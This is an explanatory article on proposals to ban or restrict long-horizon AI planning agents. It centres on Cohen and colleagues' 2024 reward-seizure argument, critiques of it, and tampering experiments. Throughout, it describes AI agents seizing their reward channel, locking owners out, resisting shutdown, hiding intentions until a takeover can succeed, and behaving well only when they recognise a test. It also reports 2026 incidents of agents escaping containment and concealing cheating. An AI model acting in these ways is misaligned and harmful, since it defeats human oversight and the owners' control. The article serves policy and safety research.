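# Proposals to ban or restrict AI agents that plan over long horizons

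## The 2024 proposal and the ideas it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is, roughly, an algorithm that compares plans and prefers the one it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues proposed that governments ban the building of LTPAs that might be capable of escaping human control. They wrote that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", and that governments should put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them.

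The rule is unusual because it applies to building a system, before anyone sells or uses it. Under the 2024 proposal, a company could not lawfully start building a sufficiently capable LTPA. The European Union's AI Act allows companies to build models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but those companies take on obligations such as technical documentation, as Osogami (2025) explains in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*.

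### Authors and origins

Michael Cohen, the lead author, was already making the case in January 2023, when he was a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford. He told British MPs that "AI" was the wrong concept to regulate, because nobody agrees on what the word covers and the danger he had in mind comes only from a specific subclass of algorithms. He suggested rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", according to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). By spring 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *'Regulating advanced AI systems' with Michael Cohen* (2024) advertised a talk on 25 March at which he was due to present the forthcoming article, and *Science*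 published the three-page article on 5 April.

Two of his co-authors are computer scientists. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and later wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside Geoffrey Hinton. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor who was then at the University of Toronto. Noam Kolt teaches in both the law faculty and the computer science school of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and was on the "red team" that probed OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI agents pose new governance challenges*. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell also signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a broader paper that *Science* published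 the next month.

### Agents, rewards and plans

Suppose the owners of a company hand its management to an AI agent and tell it to maximise a yearly profit score. This example can introduce every concept in the proposal.

Osogami quotes a textbook definition in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which includes a thermostat. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add goals to the definition and treat agency as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how intelligent the system is, how firmly it is directed at a goal, and its affordances, meaning what it is able to do. The company's agent reads sales figures and email, sets prices, signs contracts and sends messages. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely,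 so these powers are broader than they may sound.

The reward is a numerical signal that sets the agent's goal, and it doesn't involve pleasure or satisfaction. Each evening the company's accounting software works out the day's profit and sends the number to the agent, and the year's numbers add up to the yearly score. The agent can earn reward in ways the owners did not intend. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who gave evidence to the MPs alongside Cohen, described a Paris dog that was given steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine and then began pushing children in. The dog gamed its reward, but people still handed out the steak. In Cohen's examples, a dog finds the treat cupboard and a bear takes the bag of treats by force. The 2024 proposal is about this second kind of problem, called reward seizure, in which an agent takes control of the process that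 supplies its reward and of whatever could interrupt it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a system to act in ways that earn more reward. The company's agent might manage thousands of simulated businesses, and after each run the training procedure would strengthen the patterns of action that preceded high profits. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to an action. Developers could instead have used imitation learning, which trains a system to copy what good human managers do, with no score to maximise. Cohen regards imitation learning as far safer.

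A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent selects for its expected result. Some programs plan explicitly, like a classic chess program that searches through a tree of possible moves and replies. Others do something equivalent without any visible search, like a trained neural network that immediately proposes a move for a given position. Bengio and colleagues count both as planning. A regulator may find no list of options to inspect inside the second kind of program. Cohen told the MPs that rules could instead be based on the design of the algorithm that produces the network, rather than on the network's inscrutable internal workings.

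### What the planning horizon changes

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it weighs the consequences of its actions when choosing what to do. Suppose an agent runs a company that earns £1,000 a day and can choose between three plans. It can carry on as before. It can close for a day and spend £5,000 on repairing the machines, after which the company earns £1,100 a day. Or it can run the company at a loss of £3,000 a day for 100 days while it takes control of the accounting software and locks the owners out, after which the software reports a profit of £10,000 every day whatever the business does.

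| Plan | Total reward over one day | Total reward over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 3,650,000 |
| Repair the machines | −5,000 | 4,008,900 |
| Take over the accounting software | −3,000 | 35,200,000 |

An agent that counts only one day of reward carries on with its normal work. It does not even repair the machines, because the repair increases its total reward only after 61 days. An agent that counts ten years of reward chooses the takeover, which yields far more reward than its other options. The two agents may have the same intelligence, knowledge of the company and reward signal. The company may well be bankrupt by the end of the takeover plan, but the agent is maximising its reward signal, which stays high.

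The takeover might fail. Suppose the owners then catch the agent on day 100 and switch it off, so that it collects nothing more. The takeover still has a higher expected total than the repair if its chance of success is above roughly 12 per cent. An agent too weak to have a realistic chance would repair the machines and appear well behaved. A LawAI commentary on "rogue AI" uses the same kind of system as its example: a profit-maximising AI might discover that theft, extortion and threats can be profitable, and might resist its owners' attempts to redirect it or turn it off, because a system that is off makes no profit.

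In practice, RL developers often use discounting instead of a sharp cut-off. They choose a factor between 0 and 1, and each further day of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by that factor. With a daily factor of 0.9, a reward 30 days away counts for about 4 per cent of its full weight. With 0.999, a reward a year away still counts for about 69 per cent. If the days continue forever, the repair is better than carrying on once the factor exceeds about 0.984. So developers set the horizon, at least in part. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce an agent's capacity for complex and dangerous plans.

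A short horizon removes only the incentive for slow schemes. An agent that gave no weight to anything after today would still gain by rewriting today's profit figure if it could do so in a minute. Also, a trained network does not necessarily pursue exactly what its developers trained it to pursue. It can behave as intended throughout training and then turn out, in use, to have learned a somewhat different goal.

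### The argument in five steps

1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period has a reason to stop anyone from withholding it. In the words of Cohen and colleagues, this gives an advanced system a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity". They extend the point from RL agents to LTPAs in general.

2. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal the tendency. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) puts the puzzle as a question: how could anyone find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so? A fake opportunity is harmless, but a capable agent may see that it is fake.

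3. If behaviour under test is a poor guide, the law has to pick out the risky systems by their design, which is the job of the definition of an LTPA.

4. Most systems that meet the definition are too weak to escape anyone's control, so the rule also needs a threshold. An LTPA counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers train it with enough resources that it might have the capabilities for escape. Osogami notes that the article does not say how much is enough, and that training computation is the only specific criterion it offers.

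5. Regulators then forbid dangerously capable LTPAs and watch the ingredients. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting, together with production controls, meaning legal limits on making a system as opposed to limits on selling or using it.

The case for a ban depends heavily on the second step. If a regulator could reliably test for the tendency to seize control, it could license the agents that pass, and a ban on building would be hard to justify. In a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen said that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of what they are or how to make them. In his view, the rules should loosen as that science improves. The ban covers the whole category because so little is known about it, so people who accept the first step will still disagree with him here if they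 think the best way to learn about such systems is to build them under supervision.

### What the authors did not claim

The authors did not think that the AI systems of 2024 were existentially dangerous, and they found it very hard to predict when systems would become so. They did not present their rules as complete, since they expected that further institutions would be needed.

Cohen told the MPs in 2023 that he had "no idea" when superhuman AI would arrive. He concluded that governments should prepare for an early date, because a society loses little by preparing too soon but has no recourse if it prepares too late. In the 2024 interview he described the chatbots of the day as reinforcement learners, though "not very strong ones", and said that most of their ability came from imitating human text.

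The first of these limits is now the most dated. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had in recent months escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These episodes are relevant to the proposal because the systems got past controls to achieve a result. They still fall some way short of step one, in which an agent secures its reward for years ahead and keeps humans from ever taking it back.

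### Restrictions that rest on other grounds

Reward seizure is only one reason to restrict autonomous agents, and several later proposals omit it or give it less weight. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues kept the argument about reward but added that an AI could learn deception and self-preservation by imitating people. They recommended a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world.

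Osogami agrees that LTPAs should never be built, but his own rule applies however developers made the agent. He argues that people can check a single action for harm but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. He therefore wants the law to cap the number of steps an agent takes on its own, and to raise the cap only as experience shows that slightly shorter sequences are safe. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a paper from researchers at Hugging Face, opposes systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, based on the ethical values at stake at each level of autonomy.

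Most of the political proposals of September 2026 would restrict AI systems based on their capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a social media post reproduced in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), it would pause AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and punish violators with 20 years in prison. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, sees arguments for a temporary pause but thinks the bill goes too far. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called for a prohibition of superintelligence that same month. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that Bengio wants a ban on fully autonomous recursive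 self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without meaningful human oversight.

Which systems a law would ban depends on the reasons for the ban. Suppose the company's owners replaced their profit-maximiser with a system that only imitates a human manager, and let it write and run any code. Cohen would allow a pure imitator, but the Hugging Face researchers would object. Osogami's cap on unsupervised steps would seem to allow a very capable profit-maximiser with a ten-year horizon if it had to ask a person before every step, but the 2024 rule would forbid building it.

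## The reward-seizure argument behind the rule

The claim that a capable agent would seize its reward comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), published two years before the *Science* article. Osborne is the Oxford professor who testified to MPs with Cohen, and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist best known for a mathematical theory of general intelligence. The three analysed an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations, and found that it can never separate a message from what the message is about. For example, when people send a large reward to signal that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

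At the same time, Cohen and Hutter summarised the paper for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* and suggested banning agents that operate among people and use a great deal of computation to make long-term plans. The 2024 rule kept the criteria of a long horizon and heavy computation, each of which corresponds to a particular part of the argument.

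### The box and the camera

Cohen and his co-authors set aside the many worries about reward that begin with bad measurement, such as the worry that a company that rewards its agent for reported profit may get false reports. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and a wire carries the result to an RL agent as its reward.

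After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, and two explanations fit it equally well. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. These numbers have always matched, because nobody has put anything between the box and the camera. But the models predict different rewards if somebody holds a sheet of paper with a "1" written on it in front of the camera.

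An agent that tries this gets a reward of 1, whatever the box shows. This result rules out the distal model, so from then on the plan with the highest expected reward is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. The box still gives accurate readings, but they no longer affect what the agent does.

Cohen uses the example to object to the term "specification gaming", which researchers often use when an AI earns its score in an unintended way. The term suggests that a more careful designer could have specified the score correctly, but the designers in this example specified it perfectly. The problem is that any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and a capable agent that acts in the world may be able to interfere with that channel.

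In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts asked Cohen why developers couldn't drop the numerical reward and tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen answered that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions as the sentence intends, though he didn't think it impossible. His answer is dated, since language models now routinely act on written instructions. But developers use rewards to train part of that ability, so the reward channel still exists during training.

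### Six assumptions

Cohen told the podcast that his conclusion rests on six assumptions. Four of them lead to the experiment with the sheet of paper, and the other two lead from that experiment to a takeover.

The argument applies only if the agent thinks of seizing control of its reward, so Cohen assumes that it forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would. He pictures an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty rounds of each. To score above a certain level, it has to use the early rounds to work out what earns points, then apply that in the rest. He thinks many economically valuable tasks are like this, because nobody can tell the agent in advance everything that will count as success.

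Cohen also assumes that the agent acts rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when it is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. A test is a waste of time if one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than its rival and only the next five rewards matter, but a test that sacrifices little reward is worthwhile if the two are about equally plausible and the agent has years ahead of it. Cohen has himself designed, on paper, an agent that violates this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, so it avoids actions nobody has taken before. But he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy the assumption unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

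The third assumption, that the agent does not start out with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model, is the one most likely to fail for a given system. A chess program probably has such a bias, because the theory that winning produces reward is far simpler than the theory that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and gives reward when its memory registers a win. The program also has no practical way to test the difference by playing chess. An agent that runs a company has to model computers, cameras and people anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

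One of the hosts suggested training the agent out of the idea by holding up the paper a few times and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that someone would have to mark them physically, such as by pressing a button. A slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button, would still fit the evidence. Enough tricks of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen said he would like people to study whether that could work.

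The next assumption is that the agent can experiment without losing much reward. Cohen thinks this is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually find such an experiment. It fails for an agent that considers only its next few rewards, since even a quick test takes up much of that period. The argument therefore depends on a long planning horizon at this step, well before it reaches anything like a takeover.

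The last two assumptions are that some sequence of actions available to the agent would let it take over, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at any winnable game. Cohen regards the second as pretty clear. The first has the least support of the six. He argues that a takeover is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. The hosts pointed out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and he agreed that it is hard. Neither side can settle from history how hard it would be for a system much more capable than those groups.

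### Why a little tampering is not enough

An agent that only covers the camera has a bad plan, because its owners will notice and switch it off. One of the hosts thought that an agent clever enough to take over the world would find it easier to hack the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agreed that the hack is easier but said the agent would still face a shutdown the next day. The hack secures reward over the long term only if the agent also prevents anyone from undoing it.

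The agent can never be certain that its reward will continue, so it always has a reason to do more to secure it. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 will do so. If the remaining threat is a comet, it will build defences against comets. Its objective doesn't penalize using energy. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Conversation that people would end up competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and that none would be left for humans to live on.

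The last step, to extinction, requires a horizon with practically no end and a reward that stays worth protecting however small the remaining risk. An agent that counts only ten years of reward has good reason to lock its owners out but very little reason to prepare for rare threats such as comets. Nobody could switch that agent off, which is the outcome the 2024 rule is meant to prevent, so the rule does not depend on the extinction claim.

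The argument also implies that systems too weak to take over will behave well. The hosts wondered whether moderately advanced agents might cause moderate damage in the same way. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that does anything that looks bad before it has taken over will be shut off. His position is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to check, because both Cohen and someone who thinks he is wrong would expect years of good behaviour from weaker systems.

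Cohen thinks that using other AI agents to guard the strong one fails if the guards are also reward maximisers, because the strong agent can arrange maximal reward for all of them and they have no reason to refuse. He expects two equally strong agents to share control in much the same way, since both benefit from the same defences. He thinks this objection does not apply to guards that imitate people, because a chain of human imitators would act more or less like an organisation of humans.

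On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen summarised the argument by saying that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely competent at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. He admitted that this short version is "not quite careful enough". It mainly leaves out the box and the camera. An agent convinced that only the box counts might also seek power to protect its goal, but by construction it would use that power to make the world better.

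### When seizure pays

A small illustrative model shows how the horizon and the agent's capability interact. Its numbers do not come from Cohen's work. Reward is between 0 and 1 per step, where a step might be a day. An agent that works honestly earns *r* per step on average. An agent that attempts seizure spends *c* steps without reward and then succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, it earns 1 per step for the rest of its *T*-step horizon, and if it fails, it earns nothing.

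Honest work is worth *rT* and seizure is worth *p*(*T* − *c*), so seizure is the better plan when *p* is greater than *r* and the horizon *T* is longer than *pc*/(*p* − *r*).

| Honest reward per step (*r*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Steps without reward (*c*) | Seizure pays if the horizon exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 900 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 225 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 100 | 521 steps |
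| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 90 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 100 | 350 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | never |

In the last row, an agent that earns 0.8 for honest work and has a 70 per cent chance of seizing its reward never gains from trying, even if its horizon is a million steps. An agent with a 90 per cent chance has no incentive to try either if it counts only the next 500 steps. This is the reasoning behind a rule that covers only systems with both a long horizon and high capability.

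The two are linked, though, because a more capable agent succeeds more often and needs less time. In the fourth row, the agent completes its seizure in 10 steps instead of 100, and the break-even horizon falls from 900 steps to 90. A legal definition of "long" that works for one generation of systems could therefore be too permissive for the next.

The difference between 1 and *r* is the reward that people withhold. Owners who give the agent 0.5 for its ordinary work tempt it four times sooner than owners who give it 0.8. They could remove the temptation by always giving nearly the full reward, but then the reward would no longer show the agent which work was good. The example in the previous section had a much lower threshold, about 12 per cent, because the seized accounting software could report almost ten times the reward for honest work. A cap on reward makes seizure less attractive by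 limiting that gain.

A high reward is not enough to keep an agent working honestly if people can also cut it off. Suppose an agent receives 0.95 per step over a horizon of 10,000 steps and can attempt the same 100-step seizure with a 90 per cent chance of success. Honest work is worth 9,500 and seizure 8,910, so the agent works. If there is also a one in a thousand chance per step that the owners switch the agent off for good, perhaps because they have bought a better one, the expected value of honest work falls to about 950. Seizure is still worth 8,910, because *p* already includes the risk of getting caught during the attempt. Cohen's second sentence, on eliminating threats, refers to this gap.

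Formal results exist for the simpler cases. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if an agent can always take an action that yields the maximum reward, and honest work always yields less, then taking that action is strictly better than honest work. ("Wireheading" is an older name for manipulating one's own reward signal, after experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes.) The proof holds for every discount factor below 1, including zero, so it covers an agent that counts only its next reward. In the terms of the table, their agent has *c* = 0 and *p* = 1. The horizon matters only when seizure takes time or might fail, so a ban on long-horizon agents would not cover a short-horizon system that could rewrite its score instantly.

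*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related proof that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever it expects any positive value from continuing, because it receives no reward once it is off. The accompanying proof about tampering assumes that the tampered reward is more than twice as large as any legitimate one. If the tampered reward is 1, every legitimate reward must be below 0.5, which is a fairly strong assumption about how little the owners reward the agent.

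### From reward to goals in general

The argument so far concerns agents that receive rewards. The 2024 rule covers all long-term planning agents, including those that have never received a reward signal, so its wider scope needs further support.

Part of the argument comes directly from the 2022 paper, which covers any agent that learns its goal from what it observes. When Cohen explained his third assumption to the Center for AI Policy, he mentioned agents with a utility function, a rule the agent itself uses to score its situation from its observations. For example, a company agent with no reward signal might plan to maximise customer satisfaction, as calculated from survey data. Its survey database corresponds to the other agent's camera. A false entry in the database can raise its score as much as a happy customer can, and the same six assumptions lead to the same conclusion.

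Other planners have goals that don't depend on their own inputs in this way, so the proposal needs a different argument for them. Bengio and colleagues give the usual one, that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that survives and has resources, so self-preservation and power-seeking can appear as subgoals whatever the final goal is. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises some mathematical support for this from Alex Turner and colleagues, who worked out formal conditions under which the optimal strategy is to seek power, because keeping more options open raises the value an agent can achieve across many objectives.

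Control can be useful for many objectives without being very useful for a particular one. A planner that must get a town's bins emptied on schedule for the next twenty years would do slightly better if nobody could switch it off, but it would have little use for control of the national grid. How strongly a goal pushes an agent to seek control depends on the goal's size, its duration and how much the agent cares about the difference between 99.9 per cent and 100 per cent success. The legal definition mentions only duration.

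Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that nobody can infer disaster from the definition of an LTPA alone. He considers long-horizon RL agents the central example in current research, and he includes other LTPAs because nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Extending the argument from RL agents to LTPAs therefore has solid support for agents that judge their success from their own inputs. Including the rest is a precaution, and the 2022 argument does not provide the positive evidence of danger that some readers may want before a ban.

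### Bengio's version: tampering as the best policy

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, restated the argument in terms of how developers train AI systems. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the mechanism supplying reward is outside the world in which the agent acts, so the agent can earn more only by changing that world in ways the mechanism rewards. This assumption is false for a general-purpose agent with access to computers, because its reward is a value in a computer's memory and that computer is part of the world. Under assumptions from the 2022 paper that they call mild, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward therefore tampers with the mechanism.

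Proponents of the rule describe reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. But they also claim that tampering is the *correct* generalisation from the agent's training. Developers reward the agent for thousands of different tasks, and an agent that understands its own training will see that a certain memory location received a high value every time it succeeded. If it could write to that location itself, it would score perfectly on every future task, and it could do this at any moment instead of only when it had satisfied a request.

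In the box-and-camera example, the 2022 agent has to try the sheet of paper, and somebody might see it do so. The 2025 agent can work out the answer from its knowledge of computing and machine learning without tampering with anything, which removes one possible warning sign. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this takes a high level of understanding, and adds that AI companies are deliberately improving their systems' skill at AI research.

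The timing of tampering also changes. An agent that tampered too early would get caught, so its best policy is to hide its intentions until it has a workable takeover plan. The reward after a takeover could be so much larger than ordinary reward that the agent might pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. In the small model above, this means waiting until *p* is high enough.

All of this describes the optimal policy, the one that would score highest if someone could search through every possible policy. Developers instead get whatever network their training procedure happens to arrive at. To apply the argument to trained agents, Bengio and colleagues remark that such an agent goes on trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if no rewards come after release. The argument depends heavily on that remark, and it is the part that critics dispute.

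### Does training produce reward-seekers?

Turner, whose mathematics supports the general case about power, is also the best-known critic of this premise. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, an agent can have either pizza or the reward signal. A reward optimizer takes the signal, while an agent that has simply learned to like pizza takes the pizza.

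Turner argues that RL will mostly produce the pizza-eating kind of agent. In the methods he has in mind, the reward arrives after the system has acted and shapes the network from outside. It strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to well-scored behaviour, and a pattern that aims at the score itself is only one of many candidates. A host of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which after enough generations produces excellent dogs that know nothing about the competition.

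In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan ahead. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward really is the target for many RL algorithms. A game program that searches future moves for the best predicted result is aiming at its score in a straightforward sense. The 2024 definition of an LTPA describes that kind of system very well. Turner's objection is strongest for language-model agents that developers train with policy gradients, which are the agents companies are now selling.

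Cohen begins his answer to Turner by asking whether a system is really going to be far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. He also returns to the series of unfamiliar video games. An agent can only do well in them if it reads the score on the screen and treats it as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent then learns its goal from an observation, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. For an assistant chatbot, the equivalent of the score might be the words "perfect, that's great" from its user.

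Cohen then restates the disagreement in his own terms. If one person says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and another says that it just wants to win, Cohen thinks they are describing the same program, one so strongly biased towards the distal model that it never considers the alternative. In these terms, Turner is claiming that the third assumption fails for trained networks in general. This is more useful than arguing about wording, because people could measure how strongly ordinary training biases a network towards the intended reading of its reward.

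Humans look like a counterexample, because evolution selected people for the number of descendants they leave, yet few people organise their lives around that. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow optimiser that can adapt only to situations people have lived through, and sperm banks are too recent. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can train its agent on imagined cases, including imagined sperm banks, and so remove the gap between the goal and its proxies before it matters.

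These replies work better for some systems than for others. The sperm-bank argument applies only to training procedures that include a model of the world, which Turner had already excluded. The video-game argument applies only to agents that still receive signals of success while they are at work. Developers usually stop supplying reward when they release a model. Cohen responds that agents without reward will be of limited use in some contexts, but this is a prediction about what companies will want.

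Turner has also changed his view. He now thinks he overlooked that language models have read about rewards, and about AIs that chase them, before RL begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. He therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training. He has said that a system would prove him wrong if, in varied settings and without instructions to do so, it chose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

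### What trained models have done

Both sides cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to lead a version of Claude in stages towards modifying its own reward function. Bengio and colleagues present the result as evidence that leading systems are capable of weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. Turner cites it for his side because, by his count, the model modified the function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the researchers had pushed it in that direction. The two readings are compatible, since the experiment shows that a trained model can tamper with its reward function and that training had not made it do so regularly.

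Africa, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Ting ran a cleaner test of the incentive on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The researchers scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. They trained each model for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay covers.

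The researchers varied what set the reward. In the control condition, it was an external measure of accuracy. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer, and that grade became the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself with the same prompt, but the external measure set the reward. Any extra grade inflation under selfgrade compared with honest must come from control over the reward, since the self-grading is the same in both.

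On summaries, the Llama model's reward under selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20, so the self-graded model wrote worse summaries but got nearly perfect marks. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under selfgrade, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is much clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but still got 75 per cent of the sums right.

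Even in the honest condition, where models had nothing to gain from inflating their ratings, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. That part of the inflation looks like overconfidence, while control over the reward accounts for the other 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, the honest models showed almost no inflation or slightly underrated themselves.

The experiment confirms the incentive for reward seizure. Given a way to raise the score that always worked and carried no penalty, the models learned to use it within a few hundred rounds of training. But this does not show that they sought reward in Turner's sense. REINFORCE strengthens whatever came before a high reward, and a high grade always did. A model could therefore learn to write high grades without representing reward at all, as Turner's account predicts. To tell whether the models sought reward or had only learned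 to write high grades, the researchers would have had to offer the trained models an unfamiliar way to get reward and see whether they took it.

The exploit was also easy to find, because the models had to produce a grade in every round and were bound to stumble on high ones. No agent will learn to seize a company's accounts by trial and error, because its first clumsy attempts would fail and training would discourage them. A system would have to get there by reasoning about reward, the ability that Bengio and colleagues describe, and we can learn little about that ability from models as small as 7 or 8 billion parameters. Africa and Ting themselves warn that larger models might resist grade inflation or might exploit it more subtly, and that models aware of their situation could inflate grades to influence decisions about their release, even if the grades never affected the reward.

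The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable, but their motive is just as unclear, since an agent that was only trying to finish its task might have done the same.

### If the premise holds only sometimes

The evidence is consistent with a middle position, in which some training runs produce systems that pursue reward over the long term but most do not. If so, some parts of the case for the policy hold up better than others.

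The basic reason for caution holds up. Suppose each sufficiently capable long-term planning agent had a 2 per cent chance of being a reward-seeker, independently of the others. If companies built a hundred of them, the chance that at least one would be a reward-seeker is about 87 per cent. The risks are probably not independent, because developers copy each other's methods, so nearly all of the agents may be reward-seekers, or nearly none. The average risk per agent would be the same, but it would be harder for people to learn about the danger gradually. The argument for a ban then doesn't need to claim that such agents would seize control, only that people cannot tell in advance which ones would and that a single success could be irreversible.

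Turner's objection is also less reassuring than it seems. If training does not reliably make an agent want reward, it makes the agent want something else, which developers cannot choose exactly. An agent with an accidental long-term goal would still benefit from staying switched on. The 2024 definition does not mention reward, so it would cover that agent too.

The argument for treating a short training horizon as a safeguard rests on the assumption that the agent pursues the reward its developers defined, over the period they defined. If trained systems pick up other goals, those goals may extend beyond the training episode. A system trained on one-hour tasks might acquire a goal that extends over years, and one trained on year-long tasks might plan only a few hours ahead. Doubt about whether agents pursue their defined reward therefore weakens both the case against long-horizon agents and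 the case for trusting short-horizon ones.

Some measures are worth taking whether or not the premise is true. Africa and Ting's result supports keeping a system's grade out of its control, which takes little effort and requires no threshold or ban. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper altogether. Such designs would deserve an exemption if they worked in highly capable systems.

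The case for treating all capable long-term planners alike depends on how many of them would seize their reward. If nearly all would, there would be no need to sort them. If only one in fifty would, the other forty-nine could be useful, and the obvious policy would be to identify the dangerous one and license the rest. But the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe waits until it can win, so it would answer an examiner's questions the same way a harmless one would.

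## Why the proposal does not rely on safety tests

An examiner can find out whether an agent would seize control only by giving it an opportunity to do so. Suppose the owners of the company in the earlier example want to test their profit-maximising agent before they hand over the business, so they leave the accounting software unlocked and watch. If the software is real, and the agent seizes control of it and is capable enough to keep it, the owners lose the company. If the software is a copy on a disconnected machine, the company is safe, but what the owners learn depends on whether the agent believes the copy is real.

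Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that it "doesn't take a genius" for an agent that recognises a test to work out that it will reach the real world only if it passes. The agent needs neither malice nor unusual skill at lying. It gains nothing lasting by seizing the test copy of the accounts, so its best plan is to work honestly. During the test, an agent that would steal the real accounts therefore behaves exactly like one that would not.

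### Why a long record of passes might not help

Cohen accepts that tricking agents would work for a while. Researchers would build a convincing fake opportunity, catch some agents taking it, and fix or discard them. He imagines hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the most advanced agents of the day. But he thinks it is "totally predictable" that this work would be irrelevant to the first agents that can recognise a test.

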